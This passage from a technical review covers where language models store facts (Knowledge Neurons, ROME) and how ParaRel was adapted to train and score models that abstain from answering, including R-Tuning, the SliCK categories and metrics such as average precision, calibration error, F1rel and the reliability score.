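4. Of these, keep only the neurons that appear for a large share of the prompts, initially 70%.

The score in step 2 is

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂w] dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is reduced to a fraction α of that. The integral adds up the neuron's effect as its activation rises from zero to normal. With everything else held fixed, the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability that the right answer would lose if that neuron were switched off.

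The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

Text from outside ParaRel also activated the neurons. Among web passages that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, those that activated the neurons most stated that Dublin was the capital. A passage calling Dublin an "iconic destination" activated them much less.

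This is good evidence that the neurons influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the fact is stored in them. The number of neurons is small partly because the team adjusted the 70% threshold until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The overlap between facts suggests that some of the neurons belong to the relation rather than to a particular fact. A 29% drop in probability often leaves the top answer unchanged. When Dai and colleagues altered the neurons to replace one fact with another, the new answer came first in only 34.4% of cases, though it never did when they altered random neurons.

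### Does an edited fact survive rewording?

If researchers have found where a model stores a fact, they should be able to change it there, and the change should hold when the question is reworded. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built the CounterFact dataset to test this. They based it on ParaRel and, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), added data from Wikidata.

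CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with a true fact and a false one to replace it. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives the example of changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. A paraphrase prompt, "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of ___", checks whether the edit carries over to other wordings. This paraphrase is looser than most of ParaRel's, since someone's mother tongue can differ from the language of the place they come from. A neighborhood prompt, "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of ___", checks that the edit has not changed facts about other people.

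To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___" and saved the model's internal vectors. Next they added random noise to the subject, which made "Seattle" less likely. They then repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one saved vector each time, to see which ones made "Seattle" more likely again.

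Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward networks, so the team concluded that these networks recall facts about the subject.

Their editing method, ROME, changes one of these networks. It treats a matrix W in the network as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key k* represents the subject, and ROME looks for a value v* that makes the model give the new object. It then finds a new matrix Ŵ that

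minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

where K and V are the keys and values already in the memory. The new fact goes in, and the others change as little as possible.

The first two columns of the table below give the share of prompts for which the new object became more probable than the old one. The last column gives the share of prompts about other subjects for which the true object was still more probable.

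| Method, on GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Further training with a limit on changes was almost perfect on the edited prompt but failed on more than half of the paraphrases, which a test without paraphrases would have missed. Knowledge Neurons did barely better than no edit. ROME did well on all three measures, although the test for success is fairly easy, since the new object only has to score higher than the old one and need not be the model's top answer.

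### Objections to locating facts this way

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME's success confirmed, as it seemed to, that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored. It used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. If tracing had found the right layers for each fact, edits should have worked best in those layers.

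Tracing results did not predict how well ROME's edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME edits, yet ROME could still change them. ROME can therefore edit facts well without showing where they were stored.

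In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether these methods find facts at all. They applied the Knowledge Neurons method to grammar and found one BERT neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". By the same measures, this grammatical information was about as localized as ParaRel's facts. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can describe a singular noun. The researchers concluded that the neuron reflected which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

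Niu and colleagues also gave ROME harder tests than CounterFact's paraphrases. After they used it to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is ___" with Rome, but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with Ottawa. After another edit, it gave "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache but "dentist" for "tooth pain". In larger tests built from ParaRel relations, ROME changed the answer to the edited prompt at least 96% of the time, but it scored much lower on reversed facts and synonyms.

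The failure on reversed facts is not decisive, because a model may store the two directions separately, and Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME edits work in only one direction. The failure on synonyms is more damaging, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing. Niu and colleagues argued that the feed-forward networks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Whether or not that is right, neither method lets a tester tell from a model's weights whether it knows a fact, so testers who want to separate known questions from unknown ones still have to rely on the model's answers.

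## How was ParaRel turned into a test of abstention?

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had language models answer ParaRel's questions, checked the answers against the recorded objects, and trained each model to state whether it was sure. Ordinary instruction tuning pairs every question with its right answer, even if the model never learned that answer in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues argued that this teaches a model to guess, because no example shows it the response "I don't know". To correct this, their method, Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning (R-Tuning), adds expressions of doubt that match what the particular model knows.

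### From cloze prompts to questions

Zhang and colleagues worked with left-to-right models, so they turned ParaRel's cloze prompts into questions, such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?", with the answer "Bulgaria". The question form also fixes LAMA's faulty citizenship pattern, because a country's name now fits as an answer.

ParaRel supplied 253,448 prompts, with many wordings for each fact. The abstention test keeps only one question per fact, which leaves 25,133 questions in 31 relations, about a tenth of the original prompts. It therefore can't be used to measure whether a model answers consistently across different wordings, which was ParaRel's purpose. But removing the paraphrases prevents a model from learning an answer from one wording in the training set and repeating it for another wording in the test set.

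Zhang and colleagues also removed the candidate sets, so a model could give any answer. They counted an answer as correct if its first few tokens contained the recorded object. They did not require an exact match because they could not fully control the form of the output.

They then divided the questions by relation:

| Part | Relations | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | the first 15 | 5,575 |
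| In-domain test | the same 15 | 5,584 |
| Out-of-domain test | the other 16 | 13,974 |

An in-domain test question asks about a new fact but uses a relation that appeared in training. Out-of-domain questions use relations that never occurred in training, so a model trained on birthplaces might have to answer a question about manufacturers. This change of domain is fairly mild, because both groups come from Wikidata, ask for a single fact and have short answers. A model may also be able to guess in-domain answers, because it can learn each relation's common objects from the training questions.

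### Labeling and training

The base models were OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Each model answered every training question once. If LLaMA-7B correctly answered "Bulgaria" for Parvanov, the question went into its "certain" set, and if it incorrectly answered "Romania", the question went into its "uncertain" set. Each model had its own two sets, so the same question could be certain for one and uncertain for another.

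Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of turning these sets into training examples. In the main version, the recorded answer is always followed by the same question, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". In the other version, R-Tuning-R, a refusal replaces the answer to each uncertain question.

| Training method | Target if the base model was right | Target if the base model was wrong |
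|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | Bulgaria | Bulgaria |
| R-Tuning | Bulgaria, then "I am sure" | Bulgaria, then "I am unsure" |
| R-Tuning-R | Bulgaria | A refusal |

Training then lowers the usual loss for predicting text,

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers the tokens of the answer and the expression of certainty, but not those of the question. The models went through the training data once. In the test, a model first writes its answer. The tester then adds the fixed question and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence. A model trained this way therefore always gives an answer, and "unsure" serves as its abstention.

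The team preferred the main version for two reasons. Replacing answers discards correct answers that the model could learn from. It also means that when the model refuses, a tester cannot see what it would have answered.

R-Tuning-R also mixes up the two meanings of "unanswerable", which are that the model doesn't know the answer and that nobody can know it. To vary the refusals, Zhang and colleagues took 16 expressions from the work behind SelfAware, a dataset that includes questions nobody can answer. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, one trained model wrote that it is impossible to know, although the recorded answer is Paris. The scoring treats this false claim as a refusal, the same as "I do not know the answer", which a model gave to another question and which fairly describes a gap in its knowledge.

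### Labels from repeated answers

A variant called R-Tuning-U divides the questions without checking whether the answers are right. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the spread of the answers gives an uncertainty score:

u = −Σⱼ p(aⱼ | q) ln p(aⱼ | q)

Here p(aⱼ | q) is the share of the ten runs that produced answer aⱼ, and u is called the entropy. If all ten runs give "Bulgaria", u is 0. If seven give "Bulgaria", two give "Romania" and one gives "Serbia", u is 0.80. Ten different answers give 2.30, the highest possible score. Zhang and colleagues ranked the questions by u and marked the most uncertain 50% as "unsure" and the rest as "sure".

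Like ParaRel's consistency score, entropy doesn't measure correctness. If a model answers "Romania" all ten times when the recorded answer is "Bulgaria", the entropy is 0 and the question goes into the certain set. The training example still contains the recorded answer, so the model learns to write "Bulgaria" and add that it is sure, although it had never produced that answer. The method therefore needs an answer key to write the examples, though not to divide the questions.

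The researchers chose the 50% cutoff rather than measuring it. A model would learn to be sure of half the questions and doubt the other half whether it got 90% or 10% of them right. On the in-domain test questions, the three base models answered 36% to 42% correctly. If the training questions were about as hard, at least 8% to 14% of all training questions went into the certain half even though the model's single answer was wrong. R-Tuning-U still usually achieved slightly better average precision on ParaRel than the main version, so spread among answers is a useful signal despite the arbitrary cutoff.

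### What a single answer misses

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), by An, Lou and colleagues, identifies lucky guesses and formatting failures as sources of error in labels based on correctness. Both are likely with ParaRel. If a model tends to name common objects, as the majority baseline does, some questions will end up in its certain set even though it knows nothing about the people or products in them.

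Formatting can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. A base model, which has not been trained to answer questions, may begin with a remark about Parvanov's career and name Bulgaria only later. The matching rule covers only the first few tokens, so this answer would count as a miss. "USA" would also count as a miss if the database has "United States of America". Subjects with two recorded objects, such as the SNES-CD, could cause errors too. If the conversion kept both entries, the same answer would cause the question to be labeled certain in one copy and uncertain in the other.

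*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* shows how much format and wording matter on ParaRel. Its researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, which is closely related to one of Zhang and colleagues' models. They counted the facts the model got right with one randomly chosen wording, then those it got right with at least one of ParaRel's wordings. They also repeated the test with similar facts as solved examples in the prompt.

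| LLaMA2 on ParaRel | One random wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| With solved examples | 58.2% | 67.0% |

Without examples, the model failed on 65.6% of the facts when given only one wording, but it got nearly a third of these right with some other wording. Solved examples made an even larger difference, though they may also reveal which objects are common. When the researchers used software to search for the best wording of each question, the success rate rose to 71.4%. The same search got the model to produce only 3.4% of the false statements tested from CounterFact, so it was not simply making the model give whatever answer was sought.

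Zhang and colleagues' own results give another reason for doubt. The label records what a model could answer before training, but the trained model has to decide whether to answer afterwards, when it may be able to answer more. On the in-domain test, ordinary instruction tuning raised the three models' accuracy from between 36% and 42% to between 61% and 67%, so at least 24 of every 100 questions changed from wrong to right. Some of these gains may come from learning the common objects of each relation. Accuracy also rose by 7 to 9 points on the out-of-domain test, where that explanation is less plausible because the relations were new.

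The researchers checked that the certain and uncertain sets differ. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a model. For each base model, the uncertain ParaRel questions had a perplexity 9% to 14% higher than the certain ones. They also had GPT-3.5 answer the questions repeatedly. Its answers had an average entropy of 0.744 on the questions classed as uncertain for LLaMA-13B, compared with 0.436 on the certain ones.

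These checks support the view that the uncertain questions are harder. But GPT-3.5 is a different model, so its uncertainty is better evidence about the questions than about LLaMA-13B's memory. A model could learn to write "unsure" for questions about obscure subjects in general, without detecting which facts it lacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that a comparison with the pretraining data would be more rigorous, but matching the facts to such a large body of text required too many resources.

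### Four degrees of knowing a fact

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used many answers per question and four labels instead of two. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, which, like the converted ParaRel, consists of questions made from Wikidata triples. The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without instruction tuning.

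For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved examples of the same relation. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens partly by chance. That gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They called the scheme SliCK.

They then trained the model on a natural mixture of the four categories and tested it on other questions. The last column gives its accuracy at the point in training when it performed best on a separate set of questions.

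| Category | Definition | Share of questions | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but a sampled one is | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | 1.8% |

"What is the capital of Toledo District?" is a MaybeKnown question. The right answer is Punta Gorda, but with some prompts PaLM answered Belmopan, the capital of Belize, the country the district is in. If a tester took one greedy answer, as in a simple version of R-Tuning's rule, this question could be labeled known or unknown. So could every other MaybeKnown question, and these make up almost a quarter of the dataset. HighlyKnown questions would always be labeled known, and questions in the other two categories would always be labeled unknown.

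A WeaklyKnown label is poor evidence of knowledge. Scott McGrew is a journalist. When asked his profession, the model gave film director and actor as greedy answers, and its sampled answers included musician and journalist. But a model that was only guessing professions would eventually name the right one. With a 1% chance of being right on each try, it would be right at least once in 160 tries about 80% of the time. The low accuracy after training also suggests that these questions are closer to Unknown than to MaybeKnown. R-Tuning's rule puts them in the uncertain set, which is probably the right choice for abstention.

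The Unknown category was reliable, since the model rarely answered these questions correctly after training on others. With fewer than ten prompts, the category included more questions that the model later got right. Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with a method that asks the model to judge whether the recorded answer is true. When both methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, the model answered those marked by SliCK correctly much less often after training. These results are good evidence for repeated testing, although the study used a single model.

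The share of facts in each category depends on the model and the questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which applied SliCK with 20 prompts, put 46.6% of its facts in HighlyKnown and 32.4% in MaybeKnown.

### What happens when a model trains on facts it lacks

Labels also matter because the main version of R-Tuning trains a model to write the right answer even to questions it previously got wrong. Gekhman and colleagues studied the effects of such training. They kept the number of training examples fixed, varied the share from the Unknown category, and trained for up to 50 passes through the data.

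The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, it got more of the other questions wrong. The researchers summarized the effect in an equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Accuracy is a percentage, and both quantities in parentheses are shares of the whole training set. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. The effect was weaker but in the same direction for relations that did not appear in training. A model trained only on Unknown examples scored 95.6% on HighlyKnown questions at its best point in training but 55.8% after 50 passes, having lost facts that it could previously recall with every prompt.

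Most of this damage came late in training. Stopping at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, avoided nearly all of it, so R-Tuning's single pass probably does little harm. Training longer on the same examples would be more of a concern.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the approach of R-Tuning-R. They replaced the answers to the Unknown questions, which made up half of the training set, with "I don't know". At its best point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. An ordinary model, which answered every question, got 43.0% right. After 50 passes through the training data, the ordinary model had fallen to 38.8%, while the model trained to abstain was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered.

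The refusals therefore protected the model from the late decline, but some of them must have replaced answers that would have been right. The model answered about 36% of all questions correctly (58.7% × 61.8%), compared with 43% for the model that never refused.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not say

A model may know a fact even when all 170 of its answers are wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* that this is possible even after a thousand wrong answers. They tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions. The questions covered four relations with answers that are hard to guess: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author.

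They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Each question has a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and the score is

K = pairs in which the right answer ranks higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

A score of 1 means perfect knowledge of the fact. The score depends on how the tester ranks the answers. An external ranking uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, either when it generates the answer or when it judges whether the answer is true. An internal ranking uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden vectors for the question and answer and estimates whether the answer is right. If the probe ranks answers better than every external method, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

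One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. If there are two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs to compare.

| Ranking method, for Gemma 2 | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
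| Probability of judging the answer true | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

Gemma gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo 1%, so judging this question by a single answer would almost certainly have put it in the uncertain set. But the probe's ranking suggests that the model had encoded the connection with Volvo.

To get enough candidates, the team sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model mark them. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The team then added the recorded answer to the candidates, and for 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. This fell to 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the recorded answer a probability below 1%.

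Ranking is easier than recall because the correct answer is supplied among the candidates. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 other questions, so some of its success may come from regularities in the answers, as with the optimized prompts that Zhong and colleagues examined. To reduce this risk, the researchers chose relations whose answers are hard to guess. The gap was consistent across three models and four relations, which is fairly strong evidence that a wrong answer does not prove the model lacks the fact.

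The uncertain label can still be right when a model has hidden knowledge, because a label for abstention only has to predict whether the answer the model gives will be correct. If Gemma will say "BMW" whenever someone asks about the B58, it should express doubt, even if its hidden vectors contain the correct answer. Hidden knowledge does undermine the description of such questions as "outside the model's knowledge".

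The criterion still makes a large difference to how much a model appears to know. The three models' greedy answers were right for 21% of the questions on average, but at least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was right for 44%. For the strongest models, most errors may come from failing to recall stored facts. In a test of 13 models, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but often failed to recall them, especially facts about less common subjects. Letting a model reason before answering recovered some of these facts, so the label for such a model would depend on whether it was allowed to reason first.

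### Would the discarded paraphrases give better labels?

Replacing R-Tuning's rule with another test of knowledge would not necessarily help. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to compare six methods for finding gaps in a model's knowledge. One method asks the model to reconsider its own answer. When the team added small typos to the questions for Mistral-7B, only 67% of the questions this method flagged in either version were flagged in both. Shuffling the answer options lowered this to 46%. The methods also gave conflicting results, and in one case two of them agreed on only 7% of questions.

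ParaRel's paraphrases can be used to measure this instability and account for it. R-Tuning-U asks the same question ten times, and the original ParaRel has about ten prompts per fact, so asking each one once would take about as many runs. Rewording a question shows how much the answer depends on phrasing, whereas repeating it shows how much the answer varies by chance. Variation due to phrasing matters at least as much, because users will rarely phrase a question the way the training set does.

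No published study seems to have labeled questions for abstention training in this way with ParaRel's own paraphrases, but several have come close:

- *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary* sorts facts into those a model gets right in every wording, in some wordings and in none. Its researchers used ParaRel's paraphrases to compare models, not to teach them to abstain.
- *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) paraphrases the question template for each relation in PopQA, another set of factual questions, and groups a model's answers by meaning. The researchers used the groups to estimate how firmly the model remembers a fact.
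- An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained models on ParaRel and objected that a single correctness label is too coarse. They had the model answer ten times and rewarded it for being "sure" of an answer only if at least five of the ten agreed. All ten runs used the same wording, however.

Labels based on paraphrases would correct many unlucky misses, like those of LLaMA2, but would do less about guesses, because models often repeat a guess when the wording changes. Answers would also still need to be checked against the recorded answer, since Hagström and colleagues found that models often give the same wrong answer across wordings.

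Facts that a model gets right in only some wordings are the hardest to handle. One option is to leave them out of training. An, Lou and colleagues did this in a stricter variant of R-Tuning, which keeps a question only if ten sampled answers are all right or all wrong. This gives cleaner labels but may remove useful examples. In Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 study, a model trained only on MaybeKnown questions scored 43.6% overall, compared with 40.5% for one trained only on HighlyKnown questions. Neither model was trained to refuse, so the result may not apply to abstention training.

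The label could also be the share of wordings that a model gets right. If it answers eight of ten correctly, it will probably answer an eleventh correctly too, and if it answers only two correctly, it should usually abstain. Zhang and colleagues listed as a limitation that their models could express only two levels of confidence, "sure" and "unsure". A share would give a model a more precise target, and they could have calculated it from the nine tenths of ParaRel that they set aside.

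## How are answers and refusals scored?

Accuracy is a reasonable way to compare models that must answer every question. A model that may refuse can raise its accuracy simply by answering less. For models that either answer or refuse, Zhang and colleagues used

accuracy = right answers ÷ questions answered

The in-domain ParaRel test has 5,584 questions. A model that answers one easy question and refuses the other 5,583 scores 100%. Accuracy therefore means little without the answer rate:

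answer rate = questions answered ÷ all questions

Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that the model gets right.

After training with R-Tuning-R, the version that replaces uncertain answers with refusals, OpenLLaMA-3B answered 44.7% of questions and got 82.8% of those right. With a different training loss, it answered 26.5% and got 91.8% of those right. Its correct answers therefore fell from 37% to 24% of all questions, and its wrong answers fell from 8% to 2%. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

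High accuracy on answered questions could also come from facts or common objects that the model learned in the extra training. To check, Zhang and colleagues ran the base model, without the extra training, on only the questions that the trained model answered. If the base model does much better on these than on the full test, the trained model has selected questions that the base model could already answer.

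### Average precision

The main version of R-Tuning always gives an answer and then adds "sure" or "unsure". This lets a tester rank the answers instead of just counting refusals. Zhang and colleagues combined the probability of the answer with the probability of the expression of certainty into one confidence value, and sorted the answers from most to least confident. For the top k answers,

P(k) = right answers in the top k ÷ k

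R(k) = right answers in the top k ÷ all right answers

P is precision and R is recall. Average precision, or AP, is a long-established measure for ranked lists, such as the results of a search engine. For n answers and R(0) = 0, its usual form is

AP = Σₖ [R(k) − R(k−1)] × P(k), for k from 1 to n

(The formula published by Zhang and colleagues uses the precision from one place higher in the list, which leaves the first term undefined.) Recall rises only at a right answer, and by the same amount each time, so average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the right answers.

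Suppose a model gives five answers, three of them right:

| Place | Confidence | Answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | right | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 70% | wrong | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 60% | right | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| 5 | 30% | wrong | 3/5 | 3/3 |

The right answers are in places 1, 2 and 4, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 92%. It would be 100% if all three right answers came first, and 48% if both wrong answers did.

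A model that ranks its answers at random gets an AP close to its accuracy. If 60% of its answers are right, about 60% of the top 100 will be right, and about 60% of the top 1,000, so the average precision is also about 60%. The random score is higher in a very short list, because AP averages precision only at places that hold a right answer, and that one answer makes up a large part of the count. For the five answers above, the average AP over all possible orders is 73%. For a list as long as the ParaRel test, the difference from accuracy is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

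An AP score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. After R-Tuning-U, which labels questions by how much the model's answers vary, LLaMA-13B had an AP of 95.4% on the in-domain test and 80.9% on the out-of-domain test. Its accuracy was 70.5% and 48.4%, so a random ranking would also have scored much lower on the out-of-domain test. The model's AP was 84% of the way from a random ranking's score to a perfect one on the in-domain test, and 63% of the way on the out-of-domain test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenLLaMA-3B had an AP of 24.6% and an accuracy of 23.3%, so its confidence was almost useless for picking out right answers.

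AP also doesn't measure whether a model refuses at the right point. It depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence, so a model that marks every answer "unsure" can still get 100% if it gives its right answers slightly more confidence than its wrong ones. A model that is highly confident in every answer gets a low AP only if the order is also poor, although Zhang and colleagues wrote that high confidence in every answer is enough.

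### Calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether the confidence values themselves are right. The tester sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, and ten at 50% confidence and gets five right. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so its ECE is 15 points, or 0.15.

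A model can do well on ECE and badly on AP. If it gives every answer 60% confidence and 60% are right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a model that gives its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 98% has a perfect AP but is badly overconfident.

On ParaRel, Zhang and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 to 0.13 after R-Tuning-U and 0.23 to 0.29 after ordinary instruction tuning. For the models with ordinary tuning, confidence was the share of ten runs that gave the most common answer. The gap may therefore reflect differences in how confidence was measured as well as in training.

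### Comparing answers before and after training

None of these measures shows whether a model refused a question that it could have answered. To find out, An and Xu compare each model with itself before abstention training. A question is known if the initial model answered it correctly and unknown if it did not. The trained model's responses then fall into an abstention confusion matrix:

| | Answers correctly | Answers incorrectly | Abstains |
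|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unknown questions | – | N₄ | N₅ |

N₁ and N₅ count the responses that the training is meant to produce. N₂ counts questions the model used to get right and now gets wrong. N₃ counts over-refusals, and N₄ counts wrong answers to questions the model should have declined.

An and Xu count an answer followed by "unsure" as an abstention, even if the answer is right. A fact that a trained model still recalls but marks "unsure" therefore adds to N₃.

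They then calculate two F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in the same way as KAMEL's score for lists of answers. F1ans covers answering. Its precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and its recall is the share of known questions that it still answers correctly. F1abs covers abstaining, with precision as the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions and recall as the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains. Written out in counts,

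F1ans = 2N₁ ÷ (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

F1abs = 2N₅ ÷ (N₃ + N₄ + 2N₅)

N₂ counts twice in F1ans because a wrong answer to a known question lowers both precision and recall. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1rel = 2 × F1ans × F1abs ÷ (F1ans + F1abs)

Suppose a test has 500 known and 500 unknown questions, with N₁ = 400, N₂ = 20, N₃ = 80, N₄ = 100 and N₅ = 400. Then F1ans is 800/1,020 (0.78), F1abs is 800/980 (0.82), and F1rel is 0.80.

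F1rel is the harmonic mean of F1ans and F1abs, so it is zero whenever either score is zero. A model that always answers has no correct abstentions (N₅ = 0), so its F1abs is zero. A model that always refuses has no right answers (N₁ = 0), so its F1ans is zero. An ordinary average would have given the model that always refuses 0.33 on this test, because refusing all 1,000 questions gives an F1abs of 0.67.

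F1abs on its own can be very misleading on hard questions. An and Xu also tested on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where the initial Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters got 37.1% right. Refusing every question would have given an F1abs of 77%, while the seven methods they compared scored between 18% and 74%.

### Unknown questions that the trained model gets right

The confusion matrix has a dash in the cell for unknown questions that the model answers correctly. Such cases are common, since even ordinary instruction tuning makes a model answer many more ParaRel questions correctly.

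An and Xu give no rule for counting these answers. Their appendix defines the total number of questions as N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄ + N₅, which doesn't include them, and accuracy as N₁ divided by that total. Under these definitions, a trained model's accuracy could never exceed the initial model's. Yet Llama 3's accuracy on ParaRel rose from 48.8% to 59.4% with their training method, FiSCoRe, so at least 10.6% of the questions must have changed from wrong to right. An and Xu either counted these in N₁, although that row is for known questions, or calculated accuracy in some other way.

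The choice can change the result considerably. In the example above, suppose that 100 of the 400 abstentions on unknown questions were right answers instead:

| Treatment of the 100 new right answers | F1ans | F1abs | F1rel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Counted in N₁ | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Counted in N₄, as failures to abstain | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

A trained model may correctly answer questions that an earlier version of it could not. Counting these answers in N₄ would penalize the model for being right. Leaving them out avoids that, but two models trained from the same base are then scored on different sets of questions. Counting them in N₁ seems most sensible for users, who care whether an answer is right, not whether an earlier version of the model knew it. However, this makes the score a less pure measure of whether the model recognizes the limits of its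 original knowledge.

Relying on an earlier version of the model also limits the whole approach. An and Xu acknowledge that their F1 scores suit only tests of alignment methods, because the tester must know what the model could answer before alignment. Someone comparing two finished chatbots usually doesn't have that information.

### The reliability score

An earlier measure needs no record of the initial model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues proposed the reliability score, or RS, in 2024. If α is the answer rate,

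RS = α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × accuracy

In RS, accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and truthfulness is the share that it does not answer wrongly, so refusals count as truthful. RS weights truthfulness by the share of questions the model answers and accuracy by the share it refuses, so the more a model refuses, the more its score depends on accuracy. In the original worked example, the model answers 520 of 1,000 questions and gets 400 right and 120 wrong. Its truthfulness is 0.88 and its accuracy 0.40, so its RS is 0.52 × 0.88 + 0.48 × 0.40, or 0.65.

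An and Xu object that RS can reward wrong answers. They imagine a test with only unknown questions. A model that refuses them all has an answer rate and an accuracy of zero, so its RS is zero. A model that refuses half and answers the other half wrongly has an RS of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, although it is worse.

The problem also occurs on tests that include known questions, as most do. Replacing a refusal with a wrong answer raises RS whenever the model refuses clearly more than half of the questions. Suppose a test has 250 known and 750 unknown questions, and a model answers 200 of the known ones correctly and refuses the rest. Its RS is 0.36. If it then guesses wrongly on 200 of the unknown questions, its RS rises to 0.44, while its F1rel falls from 0.93 to 0.70. The objection is therefore serious for any model that faces mostly questions it cannot answer.

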